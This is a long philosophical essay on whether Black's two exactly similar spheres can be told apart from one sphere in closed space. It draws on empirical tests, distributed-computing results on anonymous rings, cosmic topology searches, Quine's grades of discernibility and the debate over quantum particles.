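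We can find the many-sphere universe in ordinary space that matches the ring by unrolling it, treating each trip round as a new stretch of a straight line. The sphere appears at 0, then at 2, 4 and 6 miles, and also at −2, −4 and −6, forming an endless row. Ayer's sounds behave in the same way, since L's circle of four sounds unrolls into an infinite series. Muller compares one sphere in a space two miles round with two spheres in Euclidean space and counts these as different worlds because their spaces have different structures. A more obvious difference is that each sphere in Muller's Euclidean world has a neighbour on one side and empty space on the other, whereas in the ring there is a sphere two miles away in both directions.

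The same difficulty affects every one-sphere space without special points, curved or not. If a straight path leads from the sphere back to itself, the reverse journey must start in a different direction. Otherwise both journeys would follow the same straight path, which would have to turn round in the middle. So the sphere has a sphere two miles away in at least two directions, whereas each of Black's spheres has one in a single direction. Adams's two descriptions therefore never match exactly if he means two globes in Euclidean space, although this is easy to miss because his neutral wording doesn't mention directions.

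For an exact match, the two-sphere universe has to be closed as well. If Castor and Pollux are opposite each other on a ring four miles round, they are two miles apart in either direction. The swap symmetry now shifts everything two miles along the ring. This shift swaps Castor and Pollux and moves every point, and doing it twice brings everything back. The midpoint proof does not apply, because there are now two midpoints, one on each side, and the shift swaps them. Folding produces a ring two miles round with one sphere.

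In both universes, a traveler who leaves a sphere in either direction along the ring reaches an exactly similar sphere after two miles, arriving on the side opposite the one they left. The shift does not turn left hands into right hands, and the folded space has no wall, axis or special point. Any local statement about distances and iron that is true in one universe is true in the other. This does not settle whether an inhabitant could tell the two universes apart in some other way.

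A curved example comes closer to Adams's words. A hypersphere is a three-dimensional space that forms the surface of a four-dimensional ball. It has no edge, and every straight path in it closes, as the equator does on Earth. If the ball has a radius of 2/π miles, or about 0.64 miles, each straight path is four miles round. If Castor and Pollux are at opposite points, an inhabitant who leaves Castor in any direction and travels straight reaches Pollux after two miles and returns to Castor after four.

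Sending every point to its opposite exchanges the two spheres and leaves no point in place. After folding, there is one sphere, and every straight path from it returns to it after two miles. Handedness is also preserved, because the mapping reverses four coordinates and four reversals cancel out, whereas the three in Black's inversion did not. Adams describes the two-globe universe as Euclidean or "gently" curved and the one-globe universe as tightly curved. In this exact pair, both spaces are equally curved at every point and differ only in how far one must travel to return to the starting point.

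The ring example works for any number of spheres. Suppose N spheres sit two miles apart on a ring 2N miles round. A two-mile shift takes each sphere to the next, and if we treat all points connected by repeated shifts as one point, we again get a single sphere on a ring two miles round. Three spheres on a six-mile ring, or a thousand on a two-thousand-mile ring, agree with Black's two on every local fact. Each sphere contains about 0.52 cubic miles of iron, so the total increases with N, but each mile of ring always has about 0.26 cubic miles. The table lists the pairs.

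| Description with more than one sphere | Description with one sphere | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Two spheres in ordinary space | Ordinary space folded at the midpoint | Yes, except at a special point, axis or wall |
| Two spheres in ordinary space | Ring two miles round | No, because the ring has a sphere in both directions |
| Endless row in ordinary space | Ring two miles round | Yes |
| Two spheres on a ring four miles round | Ring two miles round | Yes |
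| N spheres on a ring 2N miles round | Ring two miles round | Yes |
| Two opposite spheres in a hypersphere, each straight path four miles round | Folded hypersphere, each straight path two miles round | Yes |

Some many-sphere descriptions also fold into one another. Six spheres on a ring twelve miles around fold into three, two or one, depending on how many miles we shift. The descriptions with two and three spheres do not fold into each other, but both fold into the description with one sphere and unroll into the endless row.

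L's method therefore allows more descriptions than K's opponents wanted. The number of spheres on the ring can grow without limit, like the number of B's hands in Black's dialogue, but the spheres need not share a place, since each has its own two miles of space. The Identity of Indiscernibles supports the claim that there is one sphere, because it excludes every other number. Someone who insists that there are exactly two cannot appeal to it, and cannot rule out three by pointing to the distances between neighbouring spheres, because those are the same for every N.

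## Testing whether the two descriptions can be told apart

As the last section showed, if Castor and Pollux sit opposite each other on a ring four miles round, every local fact about distances and iron is the same as on a ring two miles round with one sphere. But that match holds at a single moment, and an agent living on the ring can also walk, send signals, scratch the iron and wait. If any of these procedures gives different results on the two rings, the descriptions are not empirically equivalent, and the agent can find out how many spheres there are before asking which one it wants to polish.

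### Twins who always do the same thing

Suppose the laws are deterministic (the state at one moment fixes the next) and local (what happens at a place depends only on conditions nearby). Suppose also that everything on the long ring, including its inhabitants, is initially repeated two miles further on. Then nobody on either ring can tell which one they are on.

1. Because the long ring repeats every two miles, we can lay one half over the other and get a single consistent state of the short ring. Let the short ring start in that state.
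2. Any two paired points of the long ring have identical surroundings, and so does the point of the short ring onto which they fold. Since the laws are local and deterministic, the same thing happens next at all three.
3. A moment later, therefore, the long ring still repeats every two miles and still folds onto the short one. The same reasoning covers the moment after that, and every later one.
4. What an inhabitant observes depends on what reaches its senses. The agent on the short ring, the agent on the long ring and its twin all go on having the same observations.

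The long ring has twice as many inhabitants, but each of them takes the same census and gets the same answer.

Suppose the agent ties a thread to a peg on its sphere and walks east, unwinding the thread behind it. After two miles it comes to a sphere with a thread tied to a peg and running east. It drops its own loose end, unties that thread and reels it in. On the short ring this is the agent's own thread, and on the long ring it is the twin's. Either way the agent ends up with two miles of thread.

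Black's character B counts things that nobody can examine separately by looking for their joint effect, such as the combined field of two magnetic poles. This method fails here because the field of a single pole on the short ring runs around the ring and adds to itself, so it is as strong at each point as the combined field of the two poles on the long ring.

### Coins and marks

Suppose each sphere has a fair coin that is tossed automatically every noon, with a result independent of everything else in the universe. The agent looks at the coin by its feet and then at the coin on the sphere ahead. Light crosses the two miles in about eleven millionths of a second, so the delay is negligible. If there is only one sphere, the agent is looking at the same coin twice, and the results always match. If there are two, the results match on any given day with probability 1/2, and on ten days in a row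 with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024.

After ten matching days, an agent using Bayes' rule multiplies its odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of ten matches under each. Ten matches have probability 1 if there is one sphere and 1/1024 if there are two, so even odds become 1024 to 1 in favour of one sphere, a probability of about 99.9 per cent. An agent that began by giving one sphere a probability of one in a thousand would reach about 51 per cent.

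A single mismatch would refute the one-sphere description, which rules mismatches out, but no number of matches can refute the two-sphere description. If there are two spheres, the agent will probably not wait long for a mismatch, since the first one comes on the second day on average.

The ten days of matches count against two spheres with *independent* coins. A defender of two spheres can instead propose a law that makes the coins land alike. Ten matches then have a probability of 1, just as they do on the one-sphere description, so observing them doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. Hacking's L relied on the same kind of freedom, but here the defender of two spheres needs it. The linked coins require a law connecting them with no mechanism between them, which the one-sphere description does without. The agent may reasonably give the linked coins a low initial probability,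 but the observations will not lower it.

The agent can also test with a mark, but it has to be one that its twin doesn't copy. On a symmetric, deterministic ring, an ordinary scratch is useless because the twin scratches the other sphere in the same place. If coin tosses are random, the agent can toss a coin thirty times, scratch the results into the iron as a row of thirty letters, and walk two miles to read the sphere there. If it has come back to its own sphere, it will find its own row. If it has come to another, the chance of finding the same row is about one in a billion. If rust also starts at random, the agent may not need a coin, because a brown patch at one end of the walk and clean iron at the other would show that there are two spheres.

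### Waves that fit one ring and not the other

A wave on a closed ring has to join up with itself, so a whole number of wavelengths must fit around the ring. The four-mile ring allows wavelengths of 4, 2, 4/3, 1 and 4/5 miles, and so on, while the two-mile ring allows 2, 1 and 2/3 miles, and so on. The short ring lacks every wave that fits the long ring an odd number of times, such as those of 4, 4/3 and 4/5 miles.

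The agent might therefore build a radio transmitter with a wavelength of four miles (about 46.6 kilohertz) and see whether its signal builds up. On the short ring, the signal returns after half a wavelength, so its crests meet the troughs of the signal the agent is now sending, and the two cancel. On the long ring, the wave fits, but the twin has switched on a transmitter too. The twin's signal reaches the agent half a wavelength out of step and cancels the agent's own. The agent picks up nothing in either case.

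No symmetric state can contain an odd-numbered wave, because moving such a wave two miles along the long ring puts its crests where its troughs were, while a symmetric state looks the same after the move. Random static can contain one. If the static on one half of the long ring is independent of the static on the other, the receiver will pick up some of it at a wavelength of four miles, which it never will on the short ring.

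Quantum effects could distinguish the two descriptions even without static. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026), a review of how cosmologists look for closed space, notes that closing space adds to the energy of the fields in it, much as the Casimir effect does between two conducting plates. For a massless field on an otherwise empty ring, the energy density varies as the inverse fourth power of the distance around the ring, so it is sixteen times as large on the two-mile ring as on the four-mile one. The effect is far too small for anyone to measure at this scale. In principle, though, the agent and its twin would get the same reading in a perfectly symmetric state, and that reading would differ from the one on the other ring. So exact symmetry is not enough to make the descriptions equivalent. The laws must also be local in the sense of step 2, so that nothing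 at a place depends on the length of the whole ring.

### Identical processors on a ring

Computer scientists have worked on the same problem for practical reasons. They ask what identical processors in a ring can find out about that ring if they have no names or serial numbers, all run the same program, and can each pass messages to a neighbour.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980) that no single program, run by every processor on a ring of arbitrary size, can pick out exactly one as leader in a finite time. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe her argument with a ring of four. Processors opposite each other start in the same state and receive the same messages, so they remain in the same state. If one becomes leader, so does the one opposite. The ring therefore either ends up with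 two leaders or never finishes choosing one. Inhabitants who wanted to agree on which sphere to call Castor would have the same problem.

Itai and Rodeh then ask whether the processors can work out how many of them there are. They call a program partially correct if, whenever it stops, every processor holds the right number. They distinguish two ways of stopping. In "processor termination" every processor halts and knows that it has finished. In "message termination" the messages simply cease, which an outsider watching all the links could see but the processors cannot. Their results are these:

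- Suppose a processor-terminating program is partially correct on a ring of N processors. Then it is not partially correct on a ring of twice that length.
- For processors without a common clock, no processor-terminating program finds the size of every ring with a probability of success above some fixed α, however small α is, so long as it is greater than 0.
- If the processors know some N such that the size is at least N and less than 2N, a program that uses random numbers can find the size and halt.
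- For any ε greater than 0, there is a message-terminating program that finds the size with an error probability of ε.

The proof of the N-and-2N theorem is the folding argument again. Each half of the longer ring behaves as the shorter ring does, so when the shorter ring halts with the answer N, the longer one does too, although its answer should be 2N. Random numbers don't rule out this error, because the two halves might by chance send the same messages. So no procedure that ends with the agent announcing a number is guaranteed to be right about both rings. One sphere against two is the smallest case, with N equal to 1.

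Oddly, it is easier to tell two spheres from three than one from two. An agent that knows there are either two or three spheres can settle the question with certainty, given a coin. Each sphere's inhabitant tosses to decide whether to be a candidate, and each candidate sends a signal to the next sphere in an agreed direction. If there is more than one candidate, at least one of them has another immediately behind it, hears a signal and tells everybody to start again. If there is exactly one candidate, it hears nothing, because its signal stops at the next sphere. It then marks its sphere, and somebody measures the distance round to the mark, which is four miles if there are two spheres and six if there are three. This method cannot tell one sphere from two, because a lone inhabitant hears its own signal and cannot distinguish it from a twin's. The last section found that the two-sphere and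 three-sphere rings do not fold into each other, and that matters here.

The theorem about α is less of a problem for the agent than it sounds. Itai and Rodeh prove it by taking a run that ends in the answer n on a ring of size n, then building a much longer ring out of copies of that ring. As the longer ring grows, the probability approaches 1 that some stretch of its processors will reproduce the run by chance and halt with the same answer. Suppose each inhabitant declares "there is one sphere" after ten matching days. On a ring with a thousand spheres, there is about a 62 per cent chance that somebody declares it wrongly. But Itai and Rodeh count a program as wrong if any processor is wrong, and each inhabitant's own risk is still 1 in 1024. Their proof also needs rings of unlimited length, so it does not cover an agent that knows there are at most two spheres. Such an agent can make its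 risk as small as it likes by waiting longer.

If the ring could be any length, the agent is in the position described by the last result. In Itai and Rodeh's program, every processor starts by guessing that the ring has two members. Each sends a random bit as many steps as it would take to return if the guess were right, and raises its guess if the bit that arrives doesn't match its own. If each guess must pass r rounds of testing, the probability of ending on the wrong number is at most 2^(−nr/2) for a ring of n. The processors all settle on the same number, almost certainly the right one, but none of them can ever tell that its guess is final.

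### Looking for repeats in the sky

Astronomers have a version of the agent's problem and have been collecting data on it for decades. Space may close on itself, so that light from one object reaches us by several routes and we see the object in several places. Copi and colleagues illustrate this with a universe that contains a single cactus. An inhabitant sees an endless array of cacti, each a "clone" of the one, at the distance its light has travelled. Einstein's equations help little because they are local, and spaces with the same geometry in every small region can be connected differently. Even a perfectly flat space has 18 possible topologies, and only one is the ordinary infinite space. Copi and most of the researchers behind the recent work belong to the COMPACT collaboration, which calculates what each possibility would look like from inside.

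Repeated galaxies are hard to recognize because we would see the copies at different ages and from different sides. A better target is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe. All of it set out at nearly the same time, so it reaches us from a spherical shell centred on us, about 28 billion parsecs (91 billion light-years) across. If our nearest clone is closer than this diameter, the shell around us and the shell around the clone intersect in a circle. We and the clone see this circle in different parts of the sky. Since the clone is us, our sky should contain two circles with the same sequence of warm and cool spots. Similarly, if the agent on the two-mile ring could see more than a mile each way, it would see some of the same things in both the east and the west.

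Nobody has found a matching pair. Copi and colleagues report that searches of data from NASA's WMAP satellite put our nearest clone more than 98.5 per cent of the shell's diameter away, unless it lies too close to the plane of our galaxy. Searches of data from the later Planck satellite found no matches either, and statistical comparisons of that data with particular closed spaces raised the limit to about 1.03 diameters for some of them.

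For the simplest case, a cube whose opposite faces join, *A Casimir turning point as the beginning of a small flat universe* (2026) gives the successive limits on the side as 0.92 diameters from Planck's 2013 data, 0.97 from its 2015 data and 0.985 from the circles. It reports that no published analysis has excluded a side between 0.985 and about 1.04 diameters.

These limits rule out less than they seem to. A circle search covers only closed paths that pass through our position, and most closed spaces, unlike the ring, vary from place to place. Copi and colleagues note that the shortest way round the universe could be as little as one-sixth as long elsewhere, even in the flat spaces that preserve handedness. Planck's statistical search covered only two topologies, with tight restrictions on their shapes.

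If our nearest clone is further away than the diameter of the shell, there are no circles to find, and cosmologists have to use something like the wave test. A closed space admits only certain wavelengths, which differ with direction, and this leaves faint regularities in the background radiation. Aurich, France and Steiner (2026), in *On the subtleties of statistical isotropy in cosmic topology*, simulated 100,000 skies for a cubic space to bring out one such regularity, a variation with direction in the typical size of the temperature fluctuations. The typical size was 45.2 millionths of a degree at one point and 51.5 at another. Their cube was only about a third of the minimum width that the circle searches already allow, and we can observe only one sky.

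*Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe* (Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how well data could separate two models. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the data, averaged over the data that one of the models would produce. As a loose rule of thumb, the models can be told apart once it reaches 1. The agent can calculate it for the coins. If there is really one sphere, each day adds ln 2, or about 0.69, so the total passes 1 on the second day and reaches about 6.9 on the tenth. If there are really two, the divergence is infinite from the first day, because the one-sphere description rules out a mismatch. For the universe, Mihaylov and colleagues calculate that an ideal three-dimensional map of matter could reveal closed spaces up to 25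 per cent larger than the background radiation alone could. Copi and colleagues concede that if space is much larger than that, we will probably never learn its topology.

A pair of matched circles would be strong evidence for closed space, for the same reason as the ten matching days. The evidence would also have the same gap, because an infinite universe whose contents repeated exactly from one cell to the next would produce the same circles. The calculations exclude this possibility by assuming that the primordial fluctuations in an infinite space are independent of one another, as the standard theory of the early universe predicts. Copi and colleagues treat the endless array of cacti as one of several equivalent ways to picture a universe with a single cactus, not as a rival hypothesis.

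### What equivalence requires

The two ring descriptions are empirically equivalent, then, on three conditions:

- The long ring starts in a symmetric state, and this includes its inhabitants and their instruments. A lone agent with a scratching tool would break the tie.
- The laws are local and the same at paired places, so that nothing depends on the length of the whole ring. The energy of quantum fields violates this.
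- Any chance events come out alike at paired places as a matter of law. Independent coins, rust and static violate this.

The last condition includes the phrase "as a matter of law" because two independent coins could match every day by luck. In such a universe nobody would ever see evidence of a second sphere, but the descriptions would not be equivalent, because they assign different probabilities to what observers might have seen. Equivalence is a relation between models, so one history is not enough to establish it.

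### Whether a test changes the universe

Black's character A would object to all these tests. Black's universe contains two iron spheres and no coins, so a universe with coins is a different one, and we can't learn anything about the original from what happens there. A made this objection when B appealed to a day on which the twins would stop acting alike, and B gave in.

The complaint is fair against a philosopher who adds a coin from outside, but it has much less force against an inhabitant who decides to run a test. If the laws are deterministic, the inhabitant's twin makes the same decision at the same moment, so the symmetry survives and the test shows nothing. If the laws allow independent chance events, the inhabitant's coin may well land differently from its twin's, but such events were already possible before anyone tossed a coin. Nothing an inhabitant does can turn a deterministic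 universe into one that allows independent chance events.

Black's universe probably isn't free of chance either. B stipulates that the spheres have the same temperature, and under ordinary quantum theory any iron above absolute zero gives off light at random moments. Two warm spheres a mile across would stop matching in far less than a second. B can avoid this by adopting deterministic laws, or by stipulating that every random emission on one sphere has an exact counterpart on the other. Either is allowed, since B never specified any laws. But then whether the two descriptions are equivalent depends more on the laws than on the iron or the distances, and the agent has to toss the coin to find out whether such laws hold.

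In the remaining case, B's stipulations hold and no test can tell the two descriptions apart. One can still say that if a coin had landed differently on one sphere than on the other, an inhabitant would have seen two spheres. The argument over whether the descriptions really differ depends largely on how much weight to give that counterfactual.

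## Counting the spheres by their relations

If no test from inside the universe can tell whether there is one sphere or two, the agent can rely only on the descriptions. The two-sphere description includes a distance between the spheres. In Black's dialogue, the speaker A hoped this distance would distinguish them, since each sphere is some distance from the other and at no distance from itself.

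B replies that each sphere is two miles from the centre of a sphere one mile across, and each is in the same place as itself. "The two are alike in this respect as in ..." This correctly answers A, who wanted something true of one sphere and false of the other. The swap symmetry rules out any name-free statement with one blank that is true of only one sphere. But "__ is two miles from __" has two blanks, and in ordinary space it is false whenever the same sphere fills both. A could have used that to argue that there are two spheres without finding any respect in which they differ.

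The philosopher W. V. Quine later worked out the distinctions A needed, in 1960 and 1976, and the philosopher of physics Simon Saunders then revived them. In *Are quantum particles objects?* (2006), Saunders argues that, with a few exceptions, particles can count as objects even when they are indistinguishable. Caulton and Butterfield find it ironic that Black, apparently unaware of weak discernibility, chose two weakly discernible spheres as his example of indiscernible things.

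### Quine's three grades

The grades differ in what kind of name-free statement separates two things, a and b.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely discernible | For some F: F(a), but not F(b) | A ball and a die, by "__ is spherical" |
| Relatively discernible | For some R: R(a, b), but not R(b, a) | Two sounds in an endless series of identical sounds, by "__ comes later than __" |
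| Weakly discernible | For some R: R(a, b) and R(b, a), but neither R(a, a) nor R(b, b) | Castor and Pollux, by "__ is two miles from __" |

Absolute discernibility covers differences in surroundings as well as in the things themselves. In an example from Caulton and Butterfield, "every man admires __" is true of Cleopatra and false of Caesar. The sounds are a variation on Ayer's. If the same note repeats at equal intervals for ever in both directions, no name-free statement with one blank fits one note and not another, yet of any two notes one comes later. (This assumes that time has a direction. Muller rejects the example because he thinks that physics gives it none.)

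*Weak Discernibility for Quanta, the Right Way* gives a different condition for the relative grade, that for some R and some c, R(a, c) is true and R(b, c) is false. Unless c has to be a third thing, Black's spheres meet this condition too, because Castor is two miles from Pollux and Pollux is not two miles from itself.

On the table's definitions, each grade implies the one below it.

1. Suppose F(a) is true and F(b) false. Let R(x, y) mean "F is true of x and false of y". Then R(a, b) is true and R(b, a) false, so a and b are relatively discernible.
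2. Suppose R(a, b) is true and R(b, a) false. Let S(x, y) mean "exactly one of R(x, y) and R(y, x) is true". Then S(a, b) and S(b, a) are both true. S(a, a) is false, because R(a, a) cannot differ from itself, and so is S(b, b). So a and b are weakly discernible.

The converse implications fail. The notes are relatively but not absolutely discernible, and Black's spheres are at most weakly discernible. The swap symmetry exchanges Castor and Pollux, so if R holds from Castor to Pollux, it also holds from Pollux to Castor, and the spheres are not relatively discernible.

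### From two miles to two spheres

Let D(x, y) mean "x is two miles from y", measured between centres. In ordinary space, the argument goes as follows:

1. D(Castor, Pollux) and D(Pollux, Castor) are true.
2. D(Castor, Castor) and D(Pollux, Pollux) are false, since everything is at no distance from itself.
3. Suppose that Castor and Pollux are one sphere with two names. Then whatever is true of Castor is true of Pollux, and we may write "Castor" for "Pollux" in D(Castor, Pollux).
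4. That gives D(Castor, Castor), which contradicts step 2. So there are two spheres.

The names are only a convenience, because the same result follows from "Some sphere is two miles from some sphere, and no sphere is two miles from itself."

Step 3 relies on the almost undisputed principle that if a thing has two names, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. The argument never uses the converse, the Identity of Indiscernibles. Muller reports that Bas van Fraassen and Isabelle Peschard raised this as an objection in 2008. He agrees that the argument doesn't use it but considers this an advantage, because an argument that relied on the Identity of Indiscernibles could not help to defend it.

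The argument relies on a general definition of identity that Caulton and Butterfield trace to the mathematicians David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, who did not endorse it. Under this definition, x and y are identical if and only if they agree on every basic property and, for every basic relation G and every z, G(x, z) agrees with G(y, z) and G(z, x) with G(z, y). Castor and Pollux fail the condition when G is D and z is Pollux. The result depends on which basic predicates the language has. If its only basic predicate were "is iron", the definition would imply that Black's universe contained one sphere, however far apart the lumps of iron were.

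So far the argument shows that there are at least two spheres. Muller discusses Demirli's worry that a two-place distance relation cannot distinguish Black's pair from three spheres at the corners of an equilateral triangle with two-mile sides. Muller answers that mass can distinguish them. Either the two arrangements differ in total mass, or each sphere has a third of the total in the triangle and half in the pair. A three-place relation would be simpler, since only the triangle contains three spheres that are each two miles from the other two.

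Neither method rules out extra spheres in the same places, like the extra hands in Black's dialogue, because D cannot distinguish things that are at no distance from one another. Muller thinks such coinciding spheres are logically possible, though probably contrary to the laws of nature.

### Which relations may count

The relation "is numerically different from" makes the spheres weakly discernible even without distances. Castor and Pollux are each numerically different from the other, and neither is numerically different from itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same holds for any two things. The thesis that all distinct things are at least weakly discernible is therefore trivial unless we restrict which relations count.

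Muller bans three kinds of predicate: those that contain identity, those that contain names, and those that break a symmetry of the situation. The last ban excludes some predicates that seem harmless. If the origin of a coordinate system is at Castor's centre and Pollux is two miles along one axis, "__ lies at the origin" is true of Castor alone, though it does not mention Castor. Sliding both spheres two miles back along the axis leaves the distance between them unchanged but makes the predicate true of Pollux alone. No slide, turn or reflection changes whether "is two miles from" holds between the spheres, so Muller permits it.

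According to the encyclopedia, this probably adds nothing to the older versions of the Identity of Indiscernibles, because things that differ in their relations also differ in their relational properties. Here the property is being two miles from Castor, which is not qualitative. So if there are two spheres, the qualitative version of the thesis is false, as B thought, and weak discernibility saves only a weaker version.

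The weaker thesis may still be the better one. The single sphere on the two-mile ring can be divided in thought into an eastern and a western half. A half-turn exchanges them, so they share all their qualitative properties. Anyone who uses the qualitative version to reduce two spheres to one should also reduce the two halves to one half, which is absurd. The halves are weakly discernible, however, because their centres of gravity are three-eighths of a mile apart. Space raises the same problem. Muller reports an argument by Christian Wüthrich that in a perfectly uniform space all points share their properties, so a believer in the Identity of Indiscernibles should conclude that there is only one point. Muller avoids this conclusion by discerning the points weakly. So even someone who prefers the one-sphere description has reason to replace the qualitative thesis with the weaker one, and can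 then no longer use the qualitative thesis to argue for one sphere.

### The charge of circularity

Bertrand Russell objected to this way of counting in 1903, long before Quine proposed it. He wrote that relations cannot make two things distinct, because "difference of relation presupposes two distinct terms". Steven French and Décio Krause made the same objection in 2006. Anyone who asserts D(Castor, Pollux) in ordinary space already treats Castor and Pollux as two, since the statement would be false if both names referred to one sphere, so on this view step 1 assumes the conclusion.

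Hawley (2009), in *Identity and Indiscernibility*, made the charge more exact. She used two properties that also appear in Black's dialogue, being two miles from Castor and being two miles from Pollux. In the dialogue, B claims that these are the same property. A replies that "two miles from Castor but not from Pollux" would then be a contradiction, although many bodies could fit that description. A is right, since Pollux itself fits it. But Hawley argues that each property combines the same relation with one of the spheres, so the properties differ only because the spheres do. We therefore cannot use the properties to explain why there are two spheres.

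Muller's reply separates three questions that he thinks his critics run together:

- Is there one object, or are there more?
- How could anyone find out?
- If there are more, do they also differ in some qualitative way?

The Identity of Indiscernibles is about qualitative difference between distinct things. For Muller, a description that leaves the number of things open is unfinished and not yet a counterexample. A defender may therefore assume that Castor and Pollux are two, because the conclusion adds that they stand in a permitted relation that neither bears to itself. The structure of Euclidean space, which is part of the description, supports this relation. Muller would not allow Hawley's two properties, because both contain names and break the symmetry.

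Muller also considers a defence of the principle that leaves the number of spheres open. Suppose there are spheres called Castor and Pollux, and we do not say whether they are the same sphere. If there is some distance between them, they are two weakly discernible spheres. If there is none, they are one sphere with two names. The principle appears to be safe either way. Muller rejects this defence because the second case assumes that two exactly similar spheres cannot be in one place, which an opponent of the principle would deny.

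Muller's reply answers the charge of assuming the conclusion, but it takes the number of spheres as an input, and that number is what the agent wants to know. He says to find it by reading the description, but the agent has two descriptions that give different numbers.

Wörner (2021), in *On making a difference*, looks for the weakest version of the principle that still has content. It requires any two things to differ in some way that is not even partly due to their being two. A property is trivialising for a pair if the two things differ in it partly because they are distinct. A relation is trivialising for a pair if it is distinctness itself, or if it holds between them partly because they are distinct. For example, "is Socrates or is green" is trivialising for Socrates and Plato, because Plato lacks the property partly by not being Socrates. It is not trivialising for a red ball and a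 green cube, which differ in it because of their colours.

On this account Hawley has shown too little. Even if the two properties are distinct only because the spheres are, it does not follow that this is why the spheres differ in them. They differ in them because of four facts: Castor is two miles from Pollux, Pollux is two miles from Castor, Castor is not two miles from Castor, and Pollux is not two miles from Pollux. Erica Shumener objects that the fact that nothing is two miles from itself depends on the distinctness of the things this relation holds between. Wörner answers that the argument doesn't need this general fact, only the four particular ones. He finds no good reason to think that those four depend on there being two spheres, though he doesn't claim to have proved the principle.

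### The same relation on each ring

The rings are a better test of Wörner's four facts than ordinary space, where no straight path returns to its start. Let P(x, y) mean "a straight path two miles long leads from x to y".

On the ring four miles round, P holds from Castor to Pollux and from Pollux to Castor, but not from either sphere to itself, because the shortest straight path from a sphere back to itself is four miles long. So P makes the spheres weakly discernible. On the ring two miles round, the path from the sphere leads back to that sphere, so P holds between the sphere and itself and discerns nothing. Caulton and Butterfield likewise point out in a footnote that if space is closed, a thing can be at a non-zero distance from itself, and then the distance cannot be used to discern it from anything.

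Muller disagrees, because by distance he means the length of the *shortest* path, which is zero from a thing to itself in every space, closed or not. He concludes that a cylindrical space gives exactly the four judgements that ordinary space gives. This is correct for a ring four miles round but not for a ring two miles round, the closed space in his own example, where no two places are more than a mile apart by the shortest path. "Castor is two miles from Pollux" is then false in his sense, and nothing remains to show that there are two spheres.

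Distance in Muller's sense also has identity built into it, since one of its axioms is that distance is zero only from a point to itself. He gives an alternative from Hilbert's geometry that needs no numbers, on which two points are distinct if and only if some point lies between them. But someone who leaves a sphere and walks all the way round a ring passes many points before returning to it, so by this test one sphere would count as two. Muller claims only that the test works in spaces that satisfy Hilbert's axioms, and a closed loop does not satisfy the axioms of order.

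The agent measures paths. When it reels in two miles of thread, it learns that a two-mile path joins the sphere where it started to the sphere where it stopped. Whether this is the shortest path depends on whether they are the same sphere.

Folding the long ring into the short one preserves the two positive facts, in the form "every sphere has a straight two-mile path to a sphere", but not the two negative facts. The case for two spheres therefore rests on the claim that the path from Castor does not end at Castor, and it doesn't end there because the ring is four miles round. But since everything on the ring repeats every two miles, calling it four miles round amounts to saying that the place two miles further on is a *different* place. Caulton and Butterfield recognise that whether space is closed would settle the matter for the spheres, but that this seems to depend on the same kind of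 relation between points.

Whether the charge of circularity succeeds therefore depends on what places are. If places exist independently of what occupies them, the spheres are two because they are in two places. The argument is then not circular, but it depends on a claim about space. If places differ only because different things occupy them, as B holds in the dialogue, the place two miles from Castor is a different place only because Pollux is not Castor, and the charge succeeds. Muller offers another option to someone who rejects independent places. He says that objects don't determine their spatial relations any more than they determine their masses; they simply have both. The four facts can then be basic, and two spheres follow from them. But a single sphere with a two-mile path to itself could be equally basic, and nothing in Muller's account favours one starting point over the other.

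The same holds for longer rings. On a ring six miles round, each of three spheres has a two-mile path to each of the others and none to itself, so all three are weakly discernible. On a ring with a thousand spheres, neighbours are discernible by P and more distant pairs by longer shortest paths, so the count is a thousand. Counting by weak discernibility therefore gives whatever number of spheres the model already has. The qualitative version of the Identity of Indiscernibles did settle the number, since it excluded every ring but the shortest. A version weak enough to allow Black's two spheres no longer excludes the longer rings.

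### Two electrons

Much of the interest in weak discernibility comes from quantum physics. Two electrons have the same mass and charge. In the singlet state, measuring either electron alone also gives the same probabilities for every result. Many philosophers concluded that physics had refuted the Identity of Indiscernibles.

An electron's spin, measured along any direction, comes out either "up" or "down". The singlet state of two electrons is written (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2, where the left arrow in each pair belongs to one electron and the right arrow to the other. Exchanging the electrons only reverses the sign of the whole expression, which has no observable effect. But if we measure both spins along the same direction, the results are always opposite. Saunders's example is the relation "__ has opposite spin to __", which each electron bears to the other and neither bears to itself. Muller,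 working with Saunders, extended the argument to any number of fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons and protons. Saunders does not count elementary bosons, such as photons, as objects, but Muller thinks that bosons are weakly discernible too.

Dieks and Versteegh (2007), in *Identical Quantum Particles and Weak Discernibility*, object that the argument assumes, in effect, that there are two objects for the relation to hold between. They say quantum theory does not justify this unstated premise. They accept weak discernibility for Black's spheres, where we already have two lumps of iron in mind when we ask how they are related. Measurements on the singlet always give opposite results, but it is a further step to say that two things were there beforehand. Muller can answer that the standard mathematics of quantum mechanics describes the whole as made up of subsystems, so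 the description includes two of them from the start. He also points out that after measurements in two distant places there are two located objects, much as in Black's universe. Hawley would rather treat the pair as a single whole without parts. Muller concedes that the case for particles as objects is weaker in quantum field theory, where the basic object may be a single field.

Caulton raises a more technical objection in *Discerning “indistinguishable” quantum systems*. He finds that the arguments of Saunders, Muller and Michael Seevinck use quantities that change when the particles are exchanged. Muller found the same fault with "lies at the origin". Caulton shows that symmetric quantities can replace them, so he rejects the arguments but keeps the conclusion.

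Physicists can count electrons without the relation. Muller himself suggests checking that a system still contains N particles by measuring its total mass, which is B's method of counting by a joint effect. This works because the physicist is outside the system and knows what one particle weighs. The agent knows what one sphere weighs but cannot weigh the whole ring.

### A number without a description

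Muller calls things "relationals" if they are discernible by relations but not by properties, and "individuals" if they have some permitted property that nothing else has. Caulton and Butterfield add that, in a finite universe, a thing is an individual exactly when some description fits it and nothing else. The one-blank proof shows that Castor has no such description, and being two miles from another sphere does not provide one. Muller concludes that it is meaningless to ask which sphere is Castor, because answering would require a description that does not exist.

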